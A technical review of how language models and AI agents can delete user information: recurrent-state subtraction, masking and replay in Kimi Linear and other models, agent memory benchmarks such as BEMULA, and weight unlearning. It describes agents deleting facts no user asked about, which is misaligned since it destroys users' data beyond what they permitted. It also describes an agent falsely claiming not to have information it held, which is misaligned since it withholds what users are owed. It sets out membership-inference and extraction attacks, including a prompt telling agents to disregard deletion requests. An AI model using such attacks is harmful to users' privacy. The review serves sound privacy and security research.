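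Ramesh checked the table by building up Kimi Linear's update rule one part at a time and comparing a record's effect on the state after two different continuations of equal length. When the rule only added to the state, the effect was the same after both. With decay, the effect differed by up to 10.9%, and correcting for the accumulated decay removed the difference. With the full delta rule, it differed by 12% to 49%, and the same correction still left a difference of 8% to 49%.

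A second check separated errors in transport from the effect of forcing. Ramesh first reused the later keys, values and gates from the run with the record, which made forcing zero by construction. The transported receipt then matched the record's effect to within about 6 parts in a million, so the arithmetic of the correction was right. Ramesh then used the real never-stored run as the reference. The record had changed the state by a median of 15.0% of the state's size, and subtracting the transported receipt left 12.6%. Most of the difference therefore came from forcing, the record's effect on how the model processed later text.

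### How long a statement's effect lasts

Ramesh measured how a record's effect on the recurrent state fades by adding up to 4,096 tokens of further text after invented patient records. Right after a record, the states with and without it differed by 30.8% of the size of the state without it. After 4,096 tokens, the median difference was 4.5%, and differences ranged from 0.3% to 24.2% across layers and test cases. The effect of facts about fictitious authors from a public benchmark faded similarly, to 2.9%.

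None of the corrections helped much at that distance. The transported receipt left a difference of 4.4%, and the receipt with only its decay corrected left 6.0%. Subtracting the receipt as originally saved left 27.5%, about six times the error from doing nothing, because most of the difference it recorded had since faded.

The exception was the lowest recurrent layer, where subtraction was exact in some test cases. In those cases, the layer's inputs were identical in the two runs, so there was no forcing, and the criterion predicts exact subtraction.

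Ramesh also tried recomputing the beginning of the later text exactly and transporting the remaining difference. In an attention cache, the entries just after a deleted passage change most, but the recurrent state had no similar stretch where the change was concentrated. Recomputing the first eighth of the later text left 77% of the original difference, and recomputing the first half left 56%.

### Four responses to a deletion request

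The main experiment tested what an outsider could still learn after each kind of removal. It used the 48-billion-parameter version of Kimi Linear, which has 20 recurrent layers and 7 attention layers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues introduced the design in *Kimi Linear* (2025) as a hybrid that could outperform a model using only attention.

Ramesh wrote 40 evaluation contexts, each set in one of six administrative settings, such as shipping or a laboratory. Each context contained one record to delete, three records to keep, and 128 or 1,024 tokens of neutral text after the deleted record. The record to delete gave a code for an identifier. Ramesh used another 40 contexts to calibrate the detection test, and fixed all the contexts, prompts and analysis rules before running the model on them.

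One test was a direct request for the deleted code. In the other, an attacker who already had the correct code as a guess tried to determine whether it had been in the conversation. The attacker asked about the record in three fixed ways and averaged the log probabilities the model assigned to the code. A high score suggested that the record had been there. The AUC in the table is the probability that a context that had contained the record scores higher than one that never had, so 0.5 means the attacker does no better than guessing. The last column uses a fixed threshold, which also wrongly flagged 3 of the 40 contexts that had never contained the record.

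| Response | Deleted code returned, of 40 | AUC | Contexts flagged, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1.000 | 40 |
| Instruction to forget | 33 | 1.000 | 40 |
| Subtraction alone | 40 | 1.000 | 40 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.740 | 12 |
| Masking and subtraction | 0 | 0.519 | 3 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.500 | 3 |

The model also correctly answered all 120 questions about the retained records under every response, so none of the methods worked by damaging its memory in general.

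The instruction named the record and told the model to treat it as absent. Compared with a neutral instruction of the same length, it made each token of the code only about 13% less likely on average.

Subtraction alone failed because it changed only the recurrent matrices, while the attention cache still contained the code. In one invented example, Ramesh set all the recurrent matrices to zero, and the model still gave the first token of the right code a probability of 0.881. *DASC* (2026) reports a similar result on a simple retrieval test with Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next. Zeroing the attention cache reduced accuracy to zero, while zeroing the recurrent states changed it by at most one percentage point.

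Masking therefore stopped the direct answers but left the code's tokens about 1.6 times as likely as in the never-stored state. Combining masking with subtraction removed nearly all of this difference, which suggests that most of the signal left after masking came from the recurrent matrices.

That improvement came even though subtraction left about 70% of the original difference between the recurrent state and the reference. The part it removed seems to have contained most of the information about the code, and the rest reflected how the model had processed the neutral text. This could easily be different in a real conversation, where later messages might discuss symptoms in light of a pneumonia diagnosis. The forcing would then probably contain much more information about the diagnosis than it did about the code in these tests.

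The experiment may also overstate or understate the risk in practice. The attacker needed the correct code and access to probability scores, which many services don't provide, and the test doesn't show that anyone could recover an unknown code. But the three questions were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted them might detect more. The estimates are also rough because there were only 40 contexts, and the 95% interval for masking's detection rate runs from 5% to 50%.

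### Results on other recurrent models

Ramesh also tested Mamba-2, Falcon-H1 and RWKV-7, a recurrent language model without attention, and recorded predictions before running the models. With the later inputs held fixed, Mamba-2 and Falcon-H1 needed only the decay correction, while RWKV-7 needed the full transport, consistent with the table of update rules. When the reference was a real run in which the statement was never stored, all three models showed forcing, and only replay was exact.

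Subtraction overcorrected in the two models without attention, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7. Before subtraction, the log probability of each token of the secret was higher than in the never-stored state, by 0.55 for Mamba-2 and 0.79 for RWKV-7. Afterward, it was lower than in the never-stored state, by 0.23 and 0.30. An unusually low probability can also reveal a deletion to an attacker who knows roughly what the probability should be. Subtraction made little difference in Falcon-H1 (0.80 before and 0.77 after), which still had the record in its attention cache.

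A separate test on Qwen3.5-4B used 32 records, each with a short and a long continuation. Subtraction left 52% of a record's effect on the recurrent state after about 90 tokens and 58% after about 530. In all 64 cases, replay matched the state from a run in which the record was never stored.

Rounding doesn't explain these errors. Ramesh reran eight of the Kimi Linear contexts with the original 16-bit weights and with an 8-bit version of them. In both, the error left after subtraction was more than 20,000 times the measured rounding error.

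### Replay and its costs

To replay a conversation without a statement, a program needs a recurrent state saved before that statement. In a hybrid model, it also has to cut the attention cache back to the same point.

In all 80 Kimi Linear contexts, the replayed state was identical to a state built separately without ever storing the statement. The comparison covered 80 recurrent and convolution arrays, 14 attention arrays, the position counters and the scores for every possible next token. Ramesh used the same arithmetic and divided the text into the same chunks in both runs. A server that processes the text in different chunks could produce small rounding differences even after a correct replay.

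The time needed to remove a statement by replay depends on how much text follows it. In one context with 128 records, replay took no time for the newest record, which had no text after it, and 6.70 seconds for the oldest. The average over nine positions was 3.49 seconds. Rebuilding the whole state took 6.77 seconds.

Each saved state takes 41.4 MiB, whatever the length of the text. *Tandem* (2026), which describes a system for running hybrid models on phones, reports a similar size, 50.25 MiB, for a model with 24 Gated DeltaNet layers. An operator can reduce storage by keeping fewer states, but replay then has to start further back. The times in the last three rows are estimates based on the measured times.

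| States saved in the 128-record context | Storage | Average replay time |
|---|---|---|
| Before every record | 5.22 GiB | 3.49 s |
| Before every 16th record | 0.36 GiB | 3.89 s |
| Before every 32nd record | 0.20 GiB | 4.31 s |
| Only the oldest | 0.08 GiB | 6.89 s |

Saving a state before every 16th record is the better choice here, since it takes about a fourteenth of the storage and adds only 0.4 seconds.

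Subtraction was slower than replay as well as less accurate. To transport a receipt later, the program has to log the keys, decay factors and β values of every token in all 20 recurrent layers. This log took 481 KiB per token, so a log of 88 tokens was as large as a complete saved state. Transport then took 9.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 1.32 for processing the text again. A better implementation might narrow the gap, for example by updating the receipt as each token arrives instead of keeping a log, but Ramesh did not test this.

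Serving software has started to keep similar logs for speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens at once and the main model accepts or rejects them. The server often has to undo the last few tokens. Liou and colleagues keep a saved state and the inputs of the 16 or so tokens after it, so the server can undo rejected tokens by moving a pointer. *SpecLA* (2026) stores compact update factors for the same reason.

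These logs make it easy to remove the newest tokens, but not a statement from the middle of a conversation. The server could leave out that statement's inputs and recombine the rest, but the model computed the later inputs with the statement in context. For a layer like Mamba-2, this would produce the state from Ramesh's frozen-input test, which differs from the never-stored state.

Replay can also correct a record. The program restores the earlier state, then processes the new version of the record and the later text. In one invented example, the answer changed from "Breast cancer" to "Benign breast lump" after a 55-token replay that took 0.16 seconds. Masking the original record had only made the model say that the patient had not mentioned the subject. In 12 further tests, the model always gave the new answer and never the old one, and its state matched that of a run with the corrected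 record from the start.

Errors did not build up over repeated edits. For each of six pairs of records, Ramesh deleted the two records in both possible orders, adding a new record between the deletions. After each of the 36 steps, the state matched a fresh run on the remaining records.

All of these models are much smaller than the largest hybrids. The recurrent layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro use the same update rule as Kimi Linear's, so the criterion applies to them, but the size of the errors and the resources needed for removal could differ.

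### Later messages that repeat the fact

If a user asks an assistant to delete a temporary password but a later message quotes it, replaying that message puts the password back into the state. The never-stored state also includes the later message, so a perfect match between the replayed state and the never-stored state would not reveal that the password is still there.

A stricter standard would require reconstructing the conversation as it would have gone if the user had never made the statement. The program would then have to regenerate the assistant's later replies and account for any actions the assistant had taken with its tools. Ramesh did not test this, and it would be awkward in practice because the user's later messages may respond to replies that no longer exist.

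Another option is to delete the affected replies, as Ohrimenko proposes in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026). In one example, a user mentions living in Paris and later deletes that message and the assistant's acknowledgement, but a reader can still infer the city from two later replies. Ohrimenko's rule is to delete every reply that the model wrote with the original message in its context, then every reply written with one of those in its context, and so on.

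In an ordinary chat, the context of each reply includes everything before it, so this rule removes all of the assistant's later replies. Replay would then process only what the user wrote. The rule removes fewer replies in a system that selects a few relevant messages for each reply and records which ones it used.

### Memories that keep records separate

An alternative is to use a memory in which each record keeps its own entries. Ramesh studied one in *What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (2026). Each entry has a key kᵢ, a value vᵢ and a weight αᵢ, which is zero or positive. For a query q, the memory returns

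> output = Σ αᵢ s(q, kᵢ) vᵢ / Σ αᵢ s(q, kᵢ)

where s is larger when the query and the key are closer together. A program sets the weights by fitting a boundary around the keys, a method from support-vector machines. Keys well inside the boundary get a weight of exactly zero.

An entry with zero weight adds nothing to either sum, so deleting it can't change the output for any query. The remaining weights are still an optimal fit for the remaining keys. Ramesh calls this guarantee a certificate. It follows from the formula, so it doesn't require testing the model's answers.

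The certificate covers only the present state. Ramesh gives an example with keys at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.9), where the third has zero weight. When a new key arrives at (0, −10), a fit to all four keys gives the third a weight of 0.033. The smallest circle around the keys roughly illustrates the change. With the first three keys, the circle passes through (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the third lies inside it. Once the circle also includes (0, −10), the third lies on its upper edge.

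This matters most when a program drops zero-weight entries to save space, because it may later need one of them. It also affects deletion requests, because an operator might keep a zero-weight record on the grounds that the memory doesn't use it, and a later message could bring the record back into use.

If the deleted entry has a positive weight, the program has to divide that weight among the others. The reference for checking the result is a fresh fit to the remaining keys with the same upper limit on each weight. That limit also restricts how many entries the program can delete. With 12 entries and a limit of 1/6, at least six must remain for the weights to add up to 1. To delete seven, the program would have to raise the limit and rebuild the memory.

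In 1,200 trials, a fast update completed the deletion 1,199 times, and the result usually agreed very closely with the fresh fit. The worst disagreements involved nearly identical keys with different values, where a tiny shift in weight changes which value the memory returns.

A longer test had 80 sequences of deletions and additions, 5,120 operations in total, but only 66 sequences finished at first. The fast update had sometimes returned weights outside the allowed range without reporting an error, and some of the fresh fits used as references were also invalid. When Ramesh added a check after every operation and a more precise fit whenever the check failed, all 5,120 operations succeeded. An auditor of such a memory should therefore check the returned weights directly, since neither a success message nor agreement with a reference shows that they are valid.

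These guarantees take the stored keys and values as given, but in a language model, the entries for later messages already reflect the deleted message, as in any attention cache. Ramesh measured this effect in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) by adding the same kind of memory to Gemma 3 without changing the trained weights. The program recorded which entries belonged to each exchange, so it could exclude them on request and refit the rest.

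Deletion appeared to work when Ramesh counted only the model's answers. Ramesh drew 200 replies to each of 18 questions about deleted facts. The exact answer appeared at least once for all 18 questions when the record was in place or when the model was told to forget it. After deletion, it appeared for three questions, the same three as when the model had never stored the record, so the model could apparently guess those answers.

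In one longer conversation, the user reported a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000 and later updated it to $400,000. After the update was deleted, the model correctly answered $350,000. In another, the user mentioned a spare screwdriver. After that exchange was deleted, the model still said there was one, while a model that had processed the conversation without the exchange said there wasn't.

A statistical attack on the answer probabilities also found traces. When Ramesh pooled the scores of 16 records, the AUC was 0.517, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Ramesh analyzed each record separately, all 16 AUCs were between 0.53 and 0.73. Pooling can hide a small shift within each record because the natural differences in probability between answers are larger.

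The AUC of 0.519 for masking and subtraction on Kimi Linear also came from pooled scores. An attacker who could estimate the normal score for a particular record might therefore do better than 0.519.

Keeping the records separate did not save time either. Deleting a record took a median of 25.1 seconds, about the same as rebuilding the modified memory from the remaining text (24.9 seconds). Rebuilding the cache of the unmodified Gemma model took 0.7 seconds. The program recalculated every set of weights, including those the deletion could not have affected, so a version that skipped those should be faster. It would still leave the deleted exchange's influence in the later entries. A model avoids this only if it encodes each record without access to the others, as SMem does with its blocks.

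## Deleting information from an agent's stored memory

An AI agent can remember a user for months even though its model is frozen and each session starts with an empty context. It keeps the information between sessions in a store outside the model, usually a database of text records. A program can search this store and delete individual records, which it can't do with a recurrent state. But in researchers' tests, when a user asked an agent to forget something, the agent almost never did so completely and without side effects.

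### How an agent keeps long-term memory

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, describe an agent's memory with two equations. In words, they are

> reply = model(message, recent turns, retrieved records)
>
> next memory = write(memory, recent turns, message, reply)

The model never changes, so what the agent has learned about a user in earlier sessions reaches a reply only through the retrieved records.

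Retrieval usually relies on embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. When the program saves a record, it computes an embedding for it. When a message arrives, the program computes the message's embedding, finds the five or ten records with the most similar embeddings, and puts their text into the context.

Systems differ in how they write information to memory. The simplest save every turn unchanged. Others use a language model to extract separate facts, compress several turns into a note, or link related notes, and some do several of these.

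Suppose a user writes, "I moved to 12 Mill Lane in March 2024, so please send the parcel there." The table shows where the address could be stored.

| Copy | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Saved turn | The user's message, word for word |
| Extracted fact | "Home address: 12 Mill Lane" |
| Summary | "Moved in spring, lives on Mill Lane, works nights" |
| Embeddings | A vector for each of these texts |
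| Linked note | "Nearest pharmacy: 14 Mill Lane, next door to the user" |
| The agent's own reply | "The parcel is on its way to 12 Mill Lane" |
| Inference | "Has lived in the current home for over two years" |
| Backup | All of the above, as of last night |

Whenever the agent retrieves one of these records, the address returns to the context and to everything the model computes from it. If the reply mentions the address, the agent saves the address again.

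Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use the term "split forgetting" for a deletion that works in one place while the information remains exposed in another. Their example is also an old address, which survives in a profile summary and a cached response after the original record is gone. They describe an audit in which researchers planted invented secrets in 50 long conversation histories and tried to extract them word for word. After the researchers deleted only the raw turns, the extraction score was 0.20 for one model and 0.22 for another. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the score. It fell to zero only when the researchers purged every copy or replaced each one with a marker.

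A text search would miss the inference in the table because it doesn't contain the address. A more thorough method is to delete the relevant turns and rebuild the whole memory from the rest, much as replay rebuilds a recurrent state. But a language model writes the facts and summaries and may word them differently each time, so the result would only approximate the memory as it would be if the information had never been stored. This method also requires the operator to have the original turns.

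### A benchmark for forget requests

Xie and colleagues built BEMULA, released in October 2026, to test whether an agent deletes information when a user asks it to in ordinary language. BEMULA has 50 synthetic dialogues, with 36,900 turns in 746 sessions, in which users make 135 forget requests of six types.

| Type | Requests | Example of what the user wants the agent to forget |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 32 | A routine medical examination in December 2024 |
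| Several facts | 23 | A plan to study critical care nursing, and a favourite cycling trail |
| Category | 26 | All financial information |
| Inference | 13 | How long the user has lived in their current home |
| Period | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
| Replacement | 21 | A taste for Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants, now replaced by Italian |

In BEMULA, the agent receives each request as an ordinary message. Some memory systems have a delete function that a developer could call, but the researchers never called it for the user. BEMULA therefore measures whether an agent acts on a request, not whether someone could delete the information manually.

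Each dialogue has a control version that differs only in having small talk of similar length in place of the forget requests and the agent's confirmations. After the dialogue, the agent answers questions from five sets, each in a new session, so it has to answer from memory. Retention questions ask for the target fact in the control version. Efficacy questions use the same words in the version with the request, where the agent should say it doesn't have the information or, for a replacement, give the new value. Preservation questions ask about three facts that should remain. Relearning questions test whether the agent can still store a new fact of the same kind. Attack questions are attempts to extract the deleted fact in five ways, such as an indirect question, a yes-or-no guess or an instruction to disregard earlier deletion requests.

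BEMULA gives credit for forgetting a fact only if the agent could answer the same question in the control version. Otherwise, an agent with a poor memory could score well without deleting anything. For example, LangMem, one of the systems tested, recalled only 21.9% of the target facts in the control version when running on Qwen3-32B, so it would have failed to give most of them after a forget request even if it had deleted nothing. BEMULA similarly uses preservation and relearning questions to detect agents that wipe their whole memory or stop storing anything.

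However, both versions include the fact. A model that had never stored a fact might still guess it, as Gemma 3 did in Ramesh's tests, and BEMULA would count that guess as a leak.

### Why most requests failed

Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems and a baseline called Full Context, which keeps the entire transcript in the prompt. The table gives percentage scores for two of their three language models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. "Forgot" is the score on efficacy questions, and "kept" is the score on preservation questions. Naive RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) simply saves and retrieves raw turns.

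| System | What a forget request can change | Forgot, GPT | Forgot, DeepSeek | Kept, GPT | Kept, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Context | Nothing stored; the model may obey the request | 26.8 | 53.6 | 73.3 | 46.0 |
| Naive RAG | Nothing already stored | 14.7 | 12.5 | 67.3 | 64.7 |
| Mem0 | It may update or delete facts | 8.5 | 17.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| LangMem | It may delete notes that it retrieves | 37.9 | 40.6 | 20.0 | 74.0 |
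| A-MEM | It may rewrite related notes | 33.0 | 29.5 | 59.3 | 54.0 |
| LightMem | Nothing during the dialogue | 17.9 | 12.9 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| SimpleMem | Only the notes on the turns around the request | 16.1 | 17.9 | 82.7 | 84.7 |

A request passes only if the agent correctly answers every question about it and the three preservation questions for that dialogue. LangMem with DeepSeek passed the most requests, two of 135 (1.5%). Full Context and SimpleMem each passed one with the same model, and every other combination passed none.

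This standard is very strict. The best average score on the attack questions was 36%, and at that rate an agent would withstand five independent attacks only 0.6% of the time. The attack questions alone could therefore explain pass rates near zero. The separate scores are more informative, but also low.

In most systems, a deletion request never changed the stored fact. Naive RAG saved the request as another turn, which adds another copy of the fact if the request repeats it. LightMem merges its records only when the agent is offline, and SimpleMem never edits a note after writing it. Mem0 can delete facts during a conversation but rarely did, and its wrong answers with GPT usually stated the value that should have been deleted.

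LangMem deleted most effectively, after the researchers turned on a removal feature that is off by default. With GPT, it also deleted facts that nobody had mentioned, including one user's street address. It can remove only the notes that its search finds, which probably explains why its efficacy fell from 66.7% in the shortest dialogues to 21.9% in the longest. With DeepSeek, LangMem was far more selective. The language model matters as much as the memory design because it decides what to store and delete, so a stronger model might do better than any of these.

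Full Context could only follow a deletion request as an instruction, so the most effective attack was one that told it to disregard earlier deletion requests. With GPT, it scored 9.7% against this attack. With DeepSeek, it often refused to answer. In 66 of its 81 failures on preservation questions, it wrongly answered that it did not have the information.

Indirect questions were enough to recover the fact from systems that kept it in their store. Mem0 with GPT, for example, scored 2.4% for resistance to such questions. These scores somewhat understate resistance, because an agent gets credit for resisting an attack only if that attack succeeded in the control version.

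Replacement requests usually left the old value in the store, and no system scored above 30.5% when attacks tried to retrieve it. These requests seemed to work best because, with the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. Requests about a category or a period were the hardest, since the agent has to find many separate records, and only LangMem and Full Context ever scored above 30% on them. Even requests about a single fact mostly failed. With GPT, A-MEM did best on these among the memory systems, at 46.2%, because it could overwrite the old note.

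The dialogues are synthetic and come from a single procedure, so real users may phrase requests in ways that are easier or harder to act on. A language model graded the answers, but it agreed with a human on 98 of 100 sampled items. There are too few dialogues to reliably distinguish systems that differ by a few points, but enough to show that overall scores are low.

### Facts that return from the weights

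Deleting a fact from the agent's memory may not be enough if the model's weights also contain it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this problem "backflow". Suppose a company has fine-tuned its model on old conversations, including the one with the Mill Lane address, and then deletes the address from the agent's memory. The model could still produce the address in a later reply, and the agent would save that reply as a new memory. Backflow can also happen in the other direction. If the company removes the address from the weights but not from memory, the agent can retrieve it, and the next round of fine-tuning could put it back into the weights.

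Synchronized Backflow Unlearning deletes information from both the agent's memory and the model's weights. The memory keeps a graph that records which turns each summary or other note came from. When a deletion request arrives, the program first puts the targeted turns on a blocklist so that retrieval skips them immediately. It then follows the graph to everything derived from those turns, removes notes that have no other source, and deletes the turns and their vectors. Finally, it trains the model to be as uncertain about the deleted items as a randomly initialised model. It clears the memory first so that the deleted text isn't in the context during this training.

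The method can fail on notes with several sources. A summary based on the address message and nine others still has nine sources after the deletion, so the program keeps it, and the address stays in it unless something rewrites the summary. The paper's formal definition of the method removes every derived note, which would solve this but also delete a lot of unrelated information.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a medical model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. The items to forget were 100 medical exam questions. The AUC measures how well an attacker can tell from the model's errors which questions were in its training data (0.5 is guessing).

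| What the researchers cleared | Accuracy on the 100 questions | Accuracy on other questions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Clearing only the memory hardly changed the model's answers, although the deletion had worked. In a separate test of the memory, accuracy on the deleted items fell from 78% to 14%, and in a short demonstration the agent no longer retrieved them. Most of the change in the model's answers came from the weights. The remaining 73% accuracy isn't necessarily a failure, because a medical model that had never trained on these 100 questions could probably answer many of them.

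The paper also compares ways of clearing the memory, such as rebuilding the search index. The caption for this comparison gives the number of deletions as 100, but the full method's scores are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for 1,000 deletions, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

These experiments show that a fact held in both the model's weights and the agent's memory store has to be removed from both. They don't measure how often a deleted fact returns to memory, and the paper illustrates such a return only with a case study. A fact that a user told a frozen model is unlikely to return from the weights, because the conversation never changed them. It is more likely to return from the store itself, when the agent reads the fact in a surviving summary, repeats it in a reply and saves the reply.

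### Tools as a third route

An agent that can search the web or a user's files may find deleted information again. After the Mill Lane address is deleted from memory, the agent can still read it in an order confirmation in the user's inbox and save it as a new fact. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts tools as a third channel, alongside weights and memory. It defines an agent as having forgotten something only if even the most effective permitted strategy recovers little of it through any channel.

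Their benchmark, AUBench, uses 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions each. The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models on all the authors, then applied three unlearning methods to each model to remove ten authors from its weights. They tested the resulting six versions with and without a Mem0 memory and a search tool for local web pages. The score is the percentage of word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The table gives the average for the six versions and the most striking single case, a version of Qwen3-8B.

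| Available to the agent | Average, forgotten authors | Average, other authors | Qwen3-8B case, forgotten authors | Qwen3-8B case, other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 29.7 | 34.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 |
| Weights and memory | 33.7 | 56.8 | 30.1 | 48.8 |
| Weights and search | 12.9 | 17.3 | 14.9 | 18.7 |
| All three | 20.6 | 39.8 | 36.9 | 63.0 |

In the Qwen3-8B case, the score for the forgotten authors was 43.6 before any unlearning. Unlearning looked very effective in the weights alone, but the complete agent's score was more than double that of the weights alone. Memory raised this score in five of the six versions. Testing the model alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the whole agent will reveal.

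The cause of the increase is less clear. Lin and colleagues write that memory restored access to the deleted facts, but according to a caption in the same paper, the memory and the web pages contained no record of the forgotten authors. If the caption is right, the gain must have come from elsewhere, such as traces in the weights or retrieved text that happened to share words with the correct answers. Scores for the other authors rose much more, which suggests that memory mostly improved answers in general.

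Search lowered the scores for both groups of authors, partly because some versions often returned an empty answer. In the Qwen3-8B case with all three channels, the agent used the search tool for only 0.5% of the questions about forgotten authors, so the tool can't explain the high score. Recovery of deleted facts through tools is still an obvious risk for an agent with access to someone's inbox, but this experiment didn't demonstrate it.

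### Keeping facts in a database from the start

Another approach is to train a model so that its weights never learn specific facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, using a model that looks facts up as it writes. Later work calls such systems Limited Memory Language Models, or LMLMs.

They first used a separate language model to mark the facts in Wikipedia text and rewrite each as a lookup, for example from "Napoleon" and "birthplace" to "Ajaccio". They stored these facts in a database of 54.6 million entries. They then trained the new model on the marked text but did not count its errors on the looked-up values, so it was not trained to memorise "Ajaccio" in its weights. In use, the model writes the lookup, and a program finds the closest database entry and inserts its value into the text.

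The largest of these models, with 382 million parameters, scored 31.9 on a test of factual accuracy in biographies. A model of the same size with ordinary training scored 14.0, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0. Without the database, the largest model's score dropped to 12.8. On a second test, which asks a model to complete short factual statements, removing the database lowered its score only from 58.1 to 38.5, so the weights either kept a good deal of factual knowledge or allowed the model to guess well. The ordinary model scored 52.0 on this test.

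To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues taught an existing model about fictitious authors through database lookups, then deleted the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test found no significant difference between the resulting model and one that had never learned the deleted facts, and performance on everything else stayed the same. But the test gives one result for all the deleted facts together, so it can't show whether particular facts survived or how.

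### Leftover knowledge or another path

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested where answers came from by asking each question under three conditions: with the fact in the database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval turned off. A correct answer in the third condition must come from the weights. If the answer is correct in the second condition but not the third, retrieval must have supplied the fact despite the deletion.

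They used the released model and database along with twelve small databases of their own about countries, politicians and sports. They tested 2,038 facts with six phrasings of each question, for a total of 12,228 tests. For each fact, they deleted the entry and every version of it under other names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over subjects and phrasings.

| Database | Before deletion | After deletion |
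|---|---|---|
| Released database | about 46 | 0.7 |
| Basic facts only | about 33 | 3.7 |
| Facts stored under other names | about 33 | 6.2 |
| With similar facts that have different answers | about 46 | 7.2 |
| With other facts that have the same answer | about 33 | 13.6 |

With retrieval turned off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of tests. Nearly all the correct answers after deletion therefore came through retrieval. For example, after the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the program retrieved another entry that named Washington, D.C. as the seat of the country's government.

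Deletion can fail much worse than the averages suggest. In three of the twelve small databases, the model got almost nothing right even before deletion, so its score had little room to fall. In the countries database that also contained other facts with the same answer, its score on direct questions fell only from 63% to 47%. The retrieval settings may have contributed, because the program returned the closest entry even when no entry met its normal similarity threshold.

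The figure of 0.11% should also be read with caution. The researchers had set the model to favour starting a lookup, and with retrieval off, the lookup returned "unknown", which may have made the model less likely to answer from its weights. The result shows that the model rarely produces a deleted fact under these conditions, but the earlier study's score of 38.5 without the database suggests that the weights contain more than the 0.11% figure indicates.

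### Whether moving knowledge out of the weights helps

When facts are kept in a database instead of learned in training, an administrator can search them, delete one without retraining the model, and check the result with retrieval on and off. Nobody can list the facts stored in a model's weights. But the evidence for this approach comes from small models and simple facts about named things, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a good format for other kinds of knowledge.

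The advantage is smaller for information that users give an agent, because it is already stored outside the weights. BEMULA's systems still failed to delete it, mainly because they had no working way to turn a request into a deletion or to limit the deletion to what the user meant. A better database wouldn't solve either problem, though it would make a failed deletion easier to detect.

Raeesi and Roed suggest two improvements to the database, neither of which they have tested. One is to delete every entry whose embedding is close to that of the target. This would remove the entry about the seat of government, but it could also delete an unrelated fact about the same country, much as LangMem deleted a street address that nobody had mentioned. The other is to store each fact once and have all its other names and phrasings point to that entry. In the Mill Lane example, the parcel and pharmacy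 notes would then refer to "the user's home" instead of repeating the street. Deleting one entry would remove the address from all of them, but the pharmacy's address would still reveal where the user lives.

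## What unlearning in the weights does and does not remove

The weights do not store each fact in a separate place, so removing one means changing numbers that also support the model's other abilities. Current unlearning methods are fairly good at stopping a model from giving an unwanted answer, but in most tests researchers could still recover much of the information. Even a perfect removal would cover only the weights, and the model could use the fact again if it appeared in a prompt.

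### Retraining as the standard

The goal of unlearning is the model that training without the data would have produced, much as the goal of deleting something from a conversation is the state that would exist if it had never been stored. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Xu and colleagues therefore define unlearning as exact when it produces the same probability distribution over weights as retraining without the data. Matching a retrained model's answers to a list of test questions is not enough to meet this definition.

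To check whether unlearned weights match retrained ones number by number, a developer also has to specify how the retraining would have been done. Leaving out some examples moves the others into different batches, which changes the updates and the rounding. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, kept the original schedule and gave the deleted examples zero weight. During training, a program recorded the examples, random seed and learning rate of every batch. To delete examples, it restored a copy of the weights saved before the first of them was used and repeated the rest of the training. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run built to the same specification.

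This is replay applied to training, and it has the same weakness. If k deleted examples are spread randomly over a training run, the first one comes, on average, 1/(k + 1) of the way through, so the program has to repeat an average of half the training for one example, 90% for nine and 99.8% for 400. It also needs records that most developers did not keep. Many requests are to remove a fact or an ability, which the model may have learned from documents that nobody can list.

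### How the approximate methods work

Most methods instead adjust the finished model with a short round of further training. They use a "forget set" of examples to remove and usually a "retain set" of examples on which the model should stay the same.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. The usual loss on an answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it, and training lowers this loss. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. A common version, gradient difference, also trains normally on the retain set by minimising

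> L = −L(forget) + α·L(retain)

where α sets how much the retained examples count. The first term has no lower limit, because −log p grows forever as p approaches zero. Training can therefore keep pushing until it damages the whole model.

Preference-style losses treat the unwanted answer as one that a user rejected. Negative preference optimization (NPO) compares the answer's present probability p with its probability p₀ in the original model, and minimises

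> (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

With β = 1, the loss is 1.39 at the start, when p equals p₀, and 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely. From there it can fall by at most another 0.02, so training pushes p down less strongly.

A third approach, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the weights so that text from the forget set produces disrupted internal vectors at chosen layers, while other text produces nearly the same vectors as before.

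Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven methods, including these, on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors whom a model first learns about through fine-tuning. No method met all four of their criteria, and ten failed to preserve the model's performance on the authors it was meant to remember.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

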